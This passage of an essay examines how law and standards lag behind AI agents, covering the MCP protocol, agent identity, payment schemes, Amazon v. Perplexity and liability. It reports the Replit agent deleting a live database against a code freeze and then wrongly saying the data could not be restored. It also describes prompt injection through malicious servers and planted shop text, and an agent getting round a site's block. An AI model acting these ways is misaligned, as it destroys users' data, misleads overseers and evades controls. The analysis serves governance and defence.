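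### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an AI agent ran a command that deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing without its user's approval. The user, Jason Lemkin, is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language, and had declared the freeze about nine days into the project. By Lemkin's account, the database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

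The agent wrote that it had broken Lemkin's instructions and had "panicked". That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of an error without a reliable record of what led to it. The agent also wrote that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked.

Lemkin's freeze forbade the change, but it existed only as text in the conversation. The agent still had permission to alter and delete database records, which it needed for ordinary development work. The development and live applications shared a database, so a command that would have been harmless on test data destroyed real records. An OAuth scope for "writing to the database" would also have allowed the deletion. To prevent it, Replit needed separate databases and a rule outside the agent that blocked its access to the live one.

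On 20 July, days after the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable and announced changes. Replit had begun to separate development and live databases automatically. It was also working on test environments and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. Masad pointed out that users could already restore a whole project from backup.

Most of what outsiders know comes from Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies. Both men had reputations to protect, but they agreed that an agent working on development had deleted live data. Software teams had kept test and live databases apart for decades, so Replit didn't have to invent a remedy. It could also apply one quickly because it controlled the whole platform, but the change protected only its own customers.

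### The Model Context Protocol

Agents on different platforms increasingly connect to their tools in the same way. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, released a common standard for these connections, usually called MCP (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). A developer connects a small program called an MCP server to a tool, and any AI application that follows the standard can then use the tool. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems.

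The first version had no rules for authorisation, so each developer had to decide how a server would check who was calling. The omission was partly understandable, because early servers mostly ran on the user's own computer and Anthropic said that tools for running them remotely would come later. The gap became more serious once servers could run on the internet and accept requests from strangers.

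| Version | Change to authorisation | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None specified | – |
| March 2025 | First framework, based on OAuth 2.1 | 4 months |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to the server they are meant for | 7 months |
| November 2025 | Agents can ask for extra scopes as they need them; new way to identify client software | 12 months |
| July 2026 | Checks on which sign-in service issued a code; older registration method deprecated | 20 months |
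| March 2027 (planned) | Work on agents' own identities and on delegation | 28 months |

The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for March calls the first authorization framework "comprehensive", but developers could choose whether to use it. The next revision, in June, fixed a serious security flaw. If an agent used a mail server and a malicious weather server that relied on the same sign-in service, the weather server might trick the agent's software into giving it a token that also granted access to the mail. The June rules require the software to state which server a token is for when requesting it, so the mail server can refuse a token issued for the weather server.

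The November revision of the Model Context Protocol made it easier to start an agent with few permissions. A server can request another permission scope when the agent first needs it, so the user doesn't have to approve everything at the start. Whether this happens depends on how finely the server's developer has divided the scopes.

The July 2026 revision deals with a similar confusion between sign-in services. A malicious service could get an agent's software to send it a code that a legitimate one had issued. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog recommends that sign-in services label their codes and requires the agent's software to check any label it receives. The protection is incomplete because services can omit the label. The maintainers also deprecated an older way of registering client software, but they will keep any deprecated feature for at least twelve months, so it should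 remain until at least July 2027. Dhamsania warns that servers built in the first year may still rely on assumptions that the maintainers have since dropped.

Companies have also gained more central control. In June, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced that an extension for this purpose was stable. It lets an organisation decide which servers its staff may connect to, and employees get access with a single login. This makes access easier to withdraw when somebody leaves. It also removes repeated consent requests, so the organisation's choice of permissions matters more.

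None of these revisions gave agents a standard identity separate from their users'. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), the protocol's lead maintainers, write in *The New MCP Roadmap* that authorisation still depends on a person approving access in a browser. More and more callers are agents running by themselves, acting for an absent user or passing narrower powers to other agents. The maintainers want to replace "pasted API keys and long-lived tokens" with recognised agent identities. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, the working group for this was still forming in November 2026, and the maintainers had moved the next release from December to 30 March 2027. They describe the roadmap as current thinking, so the March release may not include a finished system for delegation.

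Better sign-in rules leave other weaknesses in place. Otsuka and colleagues report that an agent signed in to an MCP server can typically use every tool on it, and that nothing links a particular action to the consent that justified it. (They also date MCP's support for OAuth 2.1 to January 2026, but the project's own changelog puts it ten months earlier.) Connecting an agent to several servers adds risk, because a malicious server can give it instructions that affect how it uses the others. Dhamsania reports a test by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which 78.3 per cent of attacks succeeded against an agent connected to five servers. The test was designed to break the agent, so the figure doesn't show how often such attacks happen in ordinary use.

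### Proposals for identifying agents

A service can set special rules for agents only if it can recognise them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes three connected systems for this. Identity binding would confirm the identity of a person or company that can be held responsible for an agent, or for one of its actions, and then attach that identity to the agent. Certification would let people make, check and withdraw claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do unsupervised. An agent ID would identify a particular running copy of an agent and hold its certificates.

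The copy matters because two people can use the same model with different instructions, tools and histories, so a bank might reasonably trust one copy and refuse the other. The link between a copy and a person need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and release it only to authorised parties, for example in a lawsuit.

Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to number plates, which connect cars to drivers through a registry. A plate identifies the owner but not the driver, and an agent ID could likewise lead an investigator to the deployer without showing who wrote the instruction that caused the harm. An agent ID is also much easier to copy than a plate, since hundreds of copies of an agent can present the same credential at once.

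*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending existing sign-in standards with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records that this user has authorised this agent, within stated limits and for a stated time. A service that receives all three can check the agent's authority without treating it as the user. The paper also suggests translating instructions in ordinary language into precise access rules that people can review. The translation could be wrong, but an error in a written rule is easier to find than one in a model's interpretation of a conversation. Under such a scheme, the database could have enforced Lemkin's freeze as a rule.

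Several organisations have proposed registers of agents. Otsuka and colleagues describe guidance that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published in October 2025. Under this guidance, organisations keep a register of trusted agents, give them short-lived tokens and block them from passing powers to one another without explicit authorisation. An industry group for "non-human identities", the accounts that software uses, wants every credential to have a named owner. A draft scheme called TRAIL would give organisations and agents different kinds of identifier and mark identities that are only self-declared.

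Some systems already in use rely on agents to describe themselves accurately. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for example, lets an agent publish a card that lists its name, skills and sign-in requirements. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the card, but no outside body checks whether its claims are true. Early American driver licences had the same weakness because they often relied on the applicant's word.

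Agent IDs also need wide adoption, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because they are useful only where services recognise them. A tool for undoing an agent's actions, such as Lemkin's rollback, is useful even if only one company has it. Companies therefore have more reason to build recovery tools for their own customers than to wait for a common identity system.

Services also have little reason to demand verified IDs while few agents have them, because a website that required them would turn away most legitimate agents.

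### Work by the standards bodies

The OpenID Foundation published a white paper on agent identity on 7 October 2025. Five months later, a group within the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that the systems agents depend on for detailed access control were "still maturing". The foundation is also working on tokens that name the agent separately from its user, which would replace the common practice of letting the agent impersonate the user.

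In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST (2026) asked how agents differ from other software, which standards apply to them and what information an agent's identity should contain. NIST intends the answers to shape a demonstration project. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session on what NIST would do next. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and a post by Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October.

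The proposed project covers agents inside an organisation but not external agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. Starting there is sensible because a company can set rules for its own agents and test them. But it does little to help a shop or an airline that needs to know whether an unfamiliar agent represents a customer.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had several drafts in progress. One, called AIMS, combines existing standards to identify an agent and link it to its owner. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its security considerations section still read "TODO Security". Another draft, from the IETF's OAuth group, would let a company's sign-in system confirm an employee's identity to other services. It reached version 4 on 21 May, according to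 the website *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026), and MCP's maintainers plan to build on it. A separate proposal, the IETF's *MCP Agent DID Framework* (2026), would give agents identifiers that don't depend on a central authority. Anyone can submit a draft of this kind, and this one lapses in February 2027 unless renewed.

### Gaps in the April 2026 review

Otsuka and colleagues examined about 80 sources and found no standard that covered an agent's identity from creation to retirement. The most mature part was authentication, which establishes which program is making a request. One system, SPIFFE, checks a running program and gives it a short-lived certificate. The payments company Block already uses SPIFFE with OAuth for agents. The certificate confirms that the right program is running but gives no information about what it will do next.

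They identified five gaps.

| Gap | Problem | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Valid credentials don't show whether an agent is following its user or an attacker | Rules that block forbidden actions before they happen |
| Onward delegation | Nobody can prove who authorised an action several agents down a chain | Tokens that name both user and agent, for one step |
| Integrity of identity | Many copies of an agent can share a credential, and attackers can take over a verified agent | Hardware checks that tie a credential to one machine |
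| Oversight and enforcement | Organisations can't see everything their agents do, and strict rules drive some users to unapproved agents | Tokens that thieves can't reuse; rapid notice of revocation |
| Cost | Checking very large numbers of actions may take too much computing | Lighter checks for low-risk actions |

Otsuka and colleagues argue that engineering alone will not close these gaps. This seems right for intent, since nobody has a reliable way to infer an agent's purpose from its credentials. The argument is less convincing for onward delegation, because their own suggestions, such as having each agent sign both the authority it receives and the authority it passes on, look like difficult but ordinary standards work.

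Permissions, like driving licences, can also limit harm without anyone having to know what the agent or driver intends. An agent that can only read a database can't delete it, whether it has made a mistake or an attacker has taken control.

The enforcement problem is harder to avoid. If a company blocks every agent without an approved identity, some employees will use unapproved agents through personal accounts, where the company can see even less. Small firms and hobbyists may also lack the staff to meet strict requirements, although their agents may be no more dangerous than anyone else's. Looser rules would let them use their agents but would also admit more unchecked ones.

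### Permissions in practice

Organisations have been giving agents more authority while these systems remain unfinished. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an October survey of 1,100 computing and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said their organisations now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62 per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. About a quarter had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval, and a similar share had seen one start an action nobody had approved.

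Most respondents thought that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked to name their two main controls, about a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other control. Instructions and constraints built into the AI itself were among the most common answers, and Lemkin had also relied on an instruction.

Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that it is hard to say in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to interrupt useful work. Organisations plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells products that restrict access, so Nandakumara has a commercial reason to stress the problem, but the explanation is plausible because a broad permission saves time immediately and any loss comes later.

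The American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommend giving every agent a distinct identity and tightly limited privileges, according to Enterprise Security Tech. A company that controls both the agent and the tool can follow this advice without any new invention.

### Dating the lag

MCP's release in November 2024 is too early for point a, since Ogburn counted from the time when use was heavy enough to do harm. The Replit deletion in July 2025 showed that an ordinary customer could lose live data through an agent's broad permissions. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building MCP connections, four times as many as earlier in the year. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly, but an increase that large still suggests that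 use grew quickly. A reasonable range for point a is July 2025 to early 2026.

Point b depends on the rule. MCP's maintainers published their first authorisation framework in March 2025, before this point a, and OAuth was much older. So the written rule for one person giving one agent limited access came early, but it was not in general force, because developers could ignore it and many organisations kept using shared keys. There was not yet a settled rule for an agent with its own identity, or for one acting on authority passed down from another agent.

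By December 2026, b had not arrived, and the lag had lasted about 11 to 17 months. Driver licences took 23 to 34 years on a comparable test. But the agent lag has not ended, and exposure has grown much faster. If MCP downloads quadrupled at a steady rate between January and July 2026, and had grown at that rate before, about three quarters of all downloads up to July came in those seven months.

The delay has two parts, as it did with workmen's compensation. Organisations have been slow to use the narrow scopes, short-lived tokens and separate test databases that already exist. Delegation through several agents and across companies still needs a workable standard, which MCP's maintainers will not release before March 2027.

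## AI agents that buy and pay

Payments are the use of AI agents most likely to avoid the lag Ogburn described, because lawmakers and banks wrote many of the rules before agents could shop. An American model law has recognised contracts made by software since 1999, and federal limits on customers' losses from stolen cards date from the 1970s. The rules are much weaker when a customer's own agent makes the mistake or when a shop refuses to deal with the agent.

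### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states, approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999. Every state except New York, which has its own statute, has adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action, or respond to one, without an individual reviewing it. Companies already had programs that reordered stock when it ran low, but the definition is broad enough to cover an AI agent too. The drafters' comments mention that artificial intelligence might produce programs able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

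Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or read the terms. A program and a person can also form one. A buyer therefore can't get out of a purchase merely because no person knew about it. According to the comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

Section 10 deals with errors. Suppose a shopper types 40 instead of 4 on a website that gives no chance to check the order. The shopper can cancel by telling the seller promptly after noticing the error and taking reasonable steps to return the goods, as long as they have not used or benefited from them. Sellers cannot remove this right by contract, but they can usually prevent it from applying by showing a confirmation page.

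This protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software. But a buyer's own AI agent may both order the 40 items and click through the confirmation page. Section 10 then leaves the dispute to the general law of mistake, under which a buyer can seldom cancel because of a one-sided error that the seller had no reason to notice. Ogburn would have recognised this as a lag, because the act's rule on errors fits agent shopping worse than it fitted the websites of 1999, even though the act was decades early in addressing whether software can make a contract.

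### When a payment is unauthorised

Regulation E, the federal rule on debit cards and electronic transfers, implements a 1978 act. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer does not benefit from it. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. Waiting longer can raise the loss to $500, or more if the customer leaves fraudulent transfers on a statement unreported for over 60 days.

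There is an exception for anyone the customer gave the card or login to. If a customer lends a debit card to a relative for $50 of groceries and the relative spends $400, the customer bears the full loss. The customer remains liable for the relative's spending until they tell the bank that the relative no longer has authority. Credit card rules cap losses at $50, with a similar exception. They also let customers dispute charges for goods that never arrived or were not as agreed, but this doesn't help when an agent chose the wrong product.

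Regulators wrote the exception for people, and how it applies to software is uncertain. If an agent is the customer's tool, the customer made the payment. If the company running the agent counts as someone the customer gave access to, the exception applies. The customer probably bears the loss either way, and disconnecting the agent may not help unless the customer also tells the bank.

Fraud is harder to classify. A bank must usually refund a customer if a thief steals a password and moves money, because the transfer is unauthorised, but it often owes nothing if the thief persuades the customer to send the money. An agent that pays a thief because of instructions hidden in a web page resembles both cases. The thief caused the payment, but did so by deceiving an agent that the customer had given access to the money.

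Small disputes of this kind have begun. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) describes an investor, Jason Yeh, who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee. The restaurant had no obvious way to know that he had asked only for a search. Section 10 would probably not help him, because he made no error in dealing with the restaurant's system. A bank could also say that he had given the assistant the means to book.

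### One purchase under Google's protocol

An agent payment protocol is a shared set of rules for showing what a customer authorised an agent to buy. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, on 16 September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. AP2 relies on "mandates", which are records signed with a cryptographic key so that others can check who signed them and whether anyone has altered them.

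Suppose a customer asks an agent for running shoes under $120 and stays to approve the purchase. In the version that Google published in 2025, the purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The agent searches and finds a pair for $110.
2. The shop draws up a cart listing the shoes, the price and the delivery details, and signs it. This commits the shop to the offer.
3. The customer's device shows the cart on a screen that the agent does not control. The customer approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the device signs it. The result is a Cart Mandate.
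4. The customer's digital wallet supplies a payment token, a substitute for the card number.
5. A separate Payment Mandate tells the card network and the customer's bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.
6. The bank approves the payment, declines it or asks the customer for another check, such as a one-time code.

A customer who doesn't want to wait can sign an Intent Mandate in advance, describing the shoes and setting a price limit and an expiry date. The agent can then buy a suitable pair when one comes on sale. If the instructions are too vague, the shop can ask the customer to come back and confirm.

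The shop can check that the customer's device signed exactly the cart the shop offered. The bank can check that the payment belongs to a signed mandate without seeing every item. The table shows how much these records would settle in a dispute.

| Customer's complaint | Signed evidence | Question that remains |
|---|---|---|
| "I never bought these" | Cart Mandate | Did somebody else use the customer's device? |
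| "The shop sent a different pair" | Cart signed by the shop | What was in the parcel? |
| "I approved the wrong pair" | Cart Mandate | Did the agent describe the shoes misleadingly? |
| "My agent bought the wrong pair while I was away" | Intent Mandate and the shop's cart | Did the shoes match the instructions, and who pays if not? |

AP2 supplies evidence, but the law and the card networks' rules still determine who pays. It would help most in a case like Yeh's, because a request to look for tables would not have produced a signed mandate to book one. It helps less against manipulation, a weakness it shares with OAuth tokens. A fraudulent shop could plant text that gets the agent to buy fake shoes for $119, and the price would be within the limit and every signature valid.

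### Competing schemes and their adoption

| Scheme | Announced | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay | 29 April 2025 | Payment tokens tied to a registered agent |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | 30 April 2025 | Payment tokens with limits set by the customer |
| Google's AP2 | 16 September 2025 | Signed mandates |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | 29 September 2025 | Payment token limited to one seller and a maximum amount |

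These schemes overlap more than they compete. Mastercard supports AP2 as well as its own system, and an agent could use a network's token to pay for a cart that the customer signed under AP2. In October 2025 Visa added a way for agents to sign their requests to a shop's website, so the shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. In March 2026 Mastercard published a format, developed with Google, for a signed record of the customer's instructions.

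Early use was small. Visa reported in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents, on a network that handles more than 250 billion payments a year. OpenAI launched its protocol with Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, and said that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. In March 2026 it retreated from this plan, saying that merchants would use their own checkouts while it focused ChatGPT on helping people find products.

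### Why the card networks moved early

Visa and Mastercard write the rules that divide card fraud losses between banks and shops, but do not bear most of those losses themselves. Federal law and the networks' own policies leave cardholders with little or none of the loss from a stolen card. For online purchases, the shop usually bears the loss, unless the bank has confirmed the customer's identity, in which case the bank generally does. Banks and shops would both have reason to turn agents away if they expected many disputed purchases.

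Banks and shops might also turn away good customers by accident. They check for automated orders because criminals use bots to test stolen cards, and a legitimate agent can look much like one of those bots. A token that identifies the agent lets the bank approve a sale it might otherwise have blocked, and the card network earns a fee on that sale. The networks also had a commercial reason to act before agents began paying by bank transfer or digital currency instead.

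Card networks could move quickly because banks and shops already accept their rules by contract, so no legislature had to vote. They had also been replacing card numbers with tokens since 2014, mainly for payments by phone. Unlike the American car insurers who fought compulsory cover for fear of state control, the networks could write the rules for agents themselves and keep the revenue.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

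The payment schemes are designed for shops that are willing to sell to agents, which Amazon was not. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

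Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay out of the parts of the site that need a login, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself through a user-agent string, a line of text that tells a website which software is visiting. Perplexity chose not to use one that revealed its Assistant, and it had a good reason, because Amazon could have used the string to block the Assistant. Developers would have the same reason to avoid proposed agent IDs if websites used the IDs mainly to keep agents out.

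Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string. On 31 October, Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, accused Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" and told it to stop.

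Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It had a helpful precedent in a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a site could revoke a company's access even when users had shared their logins. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Power Ventures broke the act by continuing to access the site after a warning letter.

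Judge Maxine Chesney applied similar reasoning on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the Assistant from those accounts. She had indicated in a tentative ruling that the decision was close. The Ninth Circuit paused the order while Perplexity appealed, and it never took effect, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

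On appeal, Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser. It argued that someone who shops on Amazon through Safari is not giving Apple access to Amazon, and that Comet users likewise did their own shopping. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, Perplexity also argued that if the Assistant did gain access, account holders had authorised it. Amazon replied that an ordinary browser passively displays pages, while Perplexity's servers direct what the Assistant does.

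The appeals court cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Writing for three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) reasoned that the federal act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and that the Assistant is a tool. Access means entering a computer system. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so on these facts the user entered Amazon's system with the tool's help. The California claim probably failed for the same reason.

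Smith distinguished the Power Ventures case partly because the judges there had assumed, without discussing it, that the company gained access. The federal act is also mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguities against liability. On Amazon's reading, prosecutors might be able to charge ordinary shoppers with helping Perplexity break in. The judges in Amazon's case also found its evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, and only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon's.

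The ruling did not decide whether a user's permission is enough when the site refuses, because the judges thought Perplexity had probably not gained access at all. They also said that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, and they left open claims for other kinds of harm. A company with more control over its agent might lose. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents which do not work through the user's computer carry more legal risk. Two agents could therefore buy the same shoes from the same account with different legal results, depending on where the software runs. That distinction makes sense in a law against hacking, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether an agent may make purchases.

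Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August decision had assessed only Amazon's chances of winning, so the case returned to the district court. Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, says Amazon is now relying on contract law.

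The evening before that filing, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Muse's users were shopping as Amazon's own customers. Amazon is also protecting more than its customers' security, since it sells its own AI agents and complained that outside agents bypass its personalised shopping pages.

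Banks have begun to refuse agents too. Vogel reports that in October JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, ruled out access for unvetted outside agents, and that the head of the brokerage Schwab said the firm was blocking unauthorised ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that customers had shared their data willingly. Banks have a stronger case than Amazon because the 1978 act requires a bank that refuses a refund to be able to show that the customer authorised the transfer.

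### Early rules and missing ones

| Question | Rule or system | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Can software make a contract? | Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | 1999 |
| Who bears the loss from a stolen card? | Federal limits on customers' losses | 1970s |
| How can a bank tell that an agent is paying? | Card network schemes and AP2 | 2025 |
| Can a shop refuse a customer's agent? | Unsettled; Amazon's contract claims are undecided | In court since November 2025 |
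| Who pays if the customer's own agent buys the wrong thing? | No specific rule | – |
| Who pays if a criminal manipulates the agent? | No specific rule | – |

Consumer laws written before AI agents existed cover some of the gaps. In the European Union and Britain, shoppers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the shopper or an agent chose the wrong shoes. The right does not cover hotel rooms or concert tickets for a set date, where an agent's mistake is hardest to reverse. US federal law has no general equivalent, so American buyers depend mostly on each shop's returns policy.

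If Yeh's booking and the disputes over Muse mark when agent purchases began to cause noticeable trouble, point a falls between August and October 2026. The contract rule came about 27 years before that, and the first card network schemes more than a year before. Rules on mistakes and manipulation were still missing in December 2026, but they were at most four months late, which is too short to call a long lag. Whether a shop can refuse an agent has been unsettled for longer, about 16 months if the question began with the barrier Amazon put up in August 2025.

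The payment schemes appeared early, but they don't cover all purchases by agents. Comet and Muse shopped on Amazon through customers' existing accounts, without identifying themselves. A bank would see an ordinary Amazon purchase, and there would be no signed cart or mandate to examine in a dispute.

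## Who is liable, and who insures, when an AI agent does harm

Agents can also injure strangers or destroy property, and payment rules don't cover these harms. Courts can decide many of the resulting claims with existing law, as they did when the first cars hit pedestrians. That law works best when one company built and ran the agent and can afford to pay damages.

### What existing law covers

Suppose a landlord uses an agent to control a building's heating. The agent turns the heating off during a frost, and a burst pipe floods the shop next door. The shopkeeper can sue the landlord for negligence. The court can ask whether the landlord tested the agent, set a minimum temperature or arranged for a warning, without having to decide whether software can be careless.

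The shopkeeper might also sue the developer. American product liability law often lets people recover damages for harm caused by a defective product without proving carelessness, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided the claim.

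Companies are also responsible for what their systems tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this defence and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The defence looks even weaker when a company has authorised an agent to act.

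Negligence law is much less useful when a loss is purely financial. In most American states, someone who loses money through a stranger's carelessness usually can't recover it unless there was also an injury or property damage. Agents that handle bookings and accounts will often cause such losses. A customer may have a contract to rely on, but software companies commonly cap their liability at roughly the fees the customer has paid.

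### Dividing the blame

The heating failure could have several causes. The model may have misread an instruction, or the company that built the agent may have left out a minimum temperature. A weather service the agent used may have supplied a wrong forecast, and the landlord may have ignored a warning. Each party can blame the others, and each holds only part of the evidence.

If one defendant can't pay, the victim's compensation depends on how the law divides liability. Suppose the flood costs the shopkeeper $100,000, and a court assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the developer, 30 per cent to the landlord and 20 per cent to the weather service, which is bankrupt. If each pays only its own share, the shopkeeper gets $80,000. Under joint and several liability, the shopkeeper can collect the full amount from either the developer or the landlord, who can then seek a contribution from the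 other. This rule protects victims, but it also encourages them to sue whoever has the most money, even if that defendant was only slightly at fault.

Proposed American laws would divide the cost differently. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to class AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Developers could be liable for defective design or failure to warn, and deployers for misuse or unauthorised changes. A deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). That would help a landlord who had used the agent properly.

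The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has published a model product liability bill for states. The bill would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, with each one's final share based on its contribution to the harm. It would also void contracts that make other businesses bear a leading developer's liability. Otherwise, a developer with more bargaining power could accept liability in court and then use such a contract to recover the money from a small customer.

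### Finding the agent responsible

Fault can be divided only if someone can establish which agent acted and for whom. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets a Claude agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent creates 17 copies of itself, consults a service running another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using nearby access points without permission, including a defence contractor's.

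The records show that an agent calling itself a particular version of Claude approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it. The open-source agents no longer exist. The user agreed only to a faster connection, and the company whose model the agent named may not have been involved. A court can't judge whether anyone was negligent until it knows who sent the agent.

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an agent's action and a responsible person "thin" identity, and compare it to the checks that banks make on their customers. The agent IDs that Chan, Wei and colleagues proposed would help establish this link. But anyone who might be liable has a reason to make an agent hard to trace, and a new copy of an agent is much easier to create than a false human identity.

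Arbel and colleagues think the law will also need "thick" identity, which would distinguish one agent from another by its lasting, coherent goals. An agent's owner may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a careful owner can't check every decision. Arbel and colleagues use the analogy of a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. If the law could punish only Wal-Mart, it would not deter the employee, who could most easily prevent the crime.

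One proposed remedy is an "A-corp", a company that identifiable people own but AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its official actions would have to carry a digital certificate, so investigators could trace the action to the owners. The agents running it would need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid incurring damages and to keep out agents with different goals. A-corps that failed to do either would tend to run out of money.

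The case for thin identity is strong because almost any liability rule needs it. The case for A-corps depends on financial penalties reliably deterring agents, which is much less certain. An owner could also leave an A-corp with almost no assets, which would put its victims in the same position as people hit by an uninsured driver. A minimum reserve or compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, but someone would have to decide how much was enough.

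### Europe's rules for defective software

The European Union has made the largest change to liability law so far. Since 1985 its rules had made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even without proof of carelessness, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

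A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| Harm from a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A heating failure injures a tenant | Yes |
| A burst pipe ruins a shop's stock | No, because the shop uses the stock only for business |
| The agent permanently deletes family photographs | Yes, for the resulting financial loss |
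| The agent deletes a company's customer database | No |
| The agent books forty tickets instead of four | No, because the loss is purely financial |

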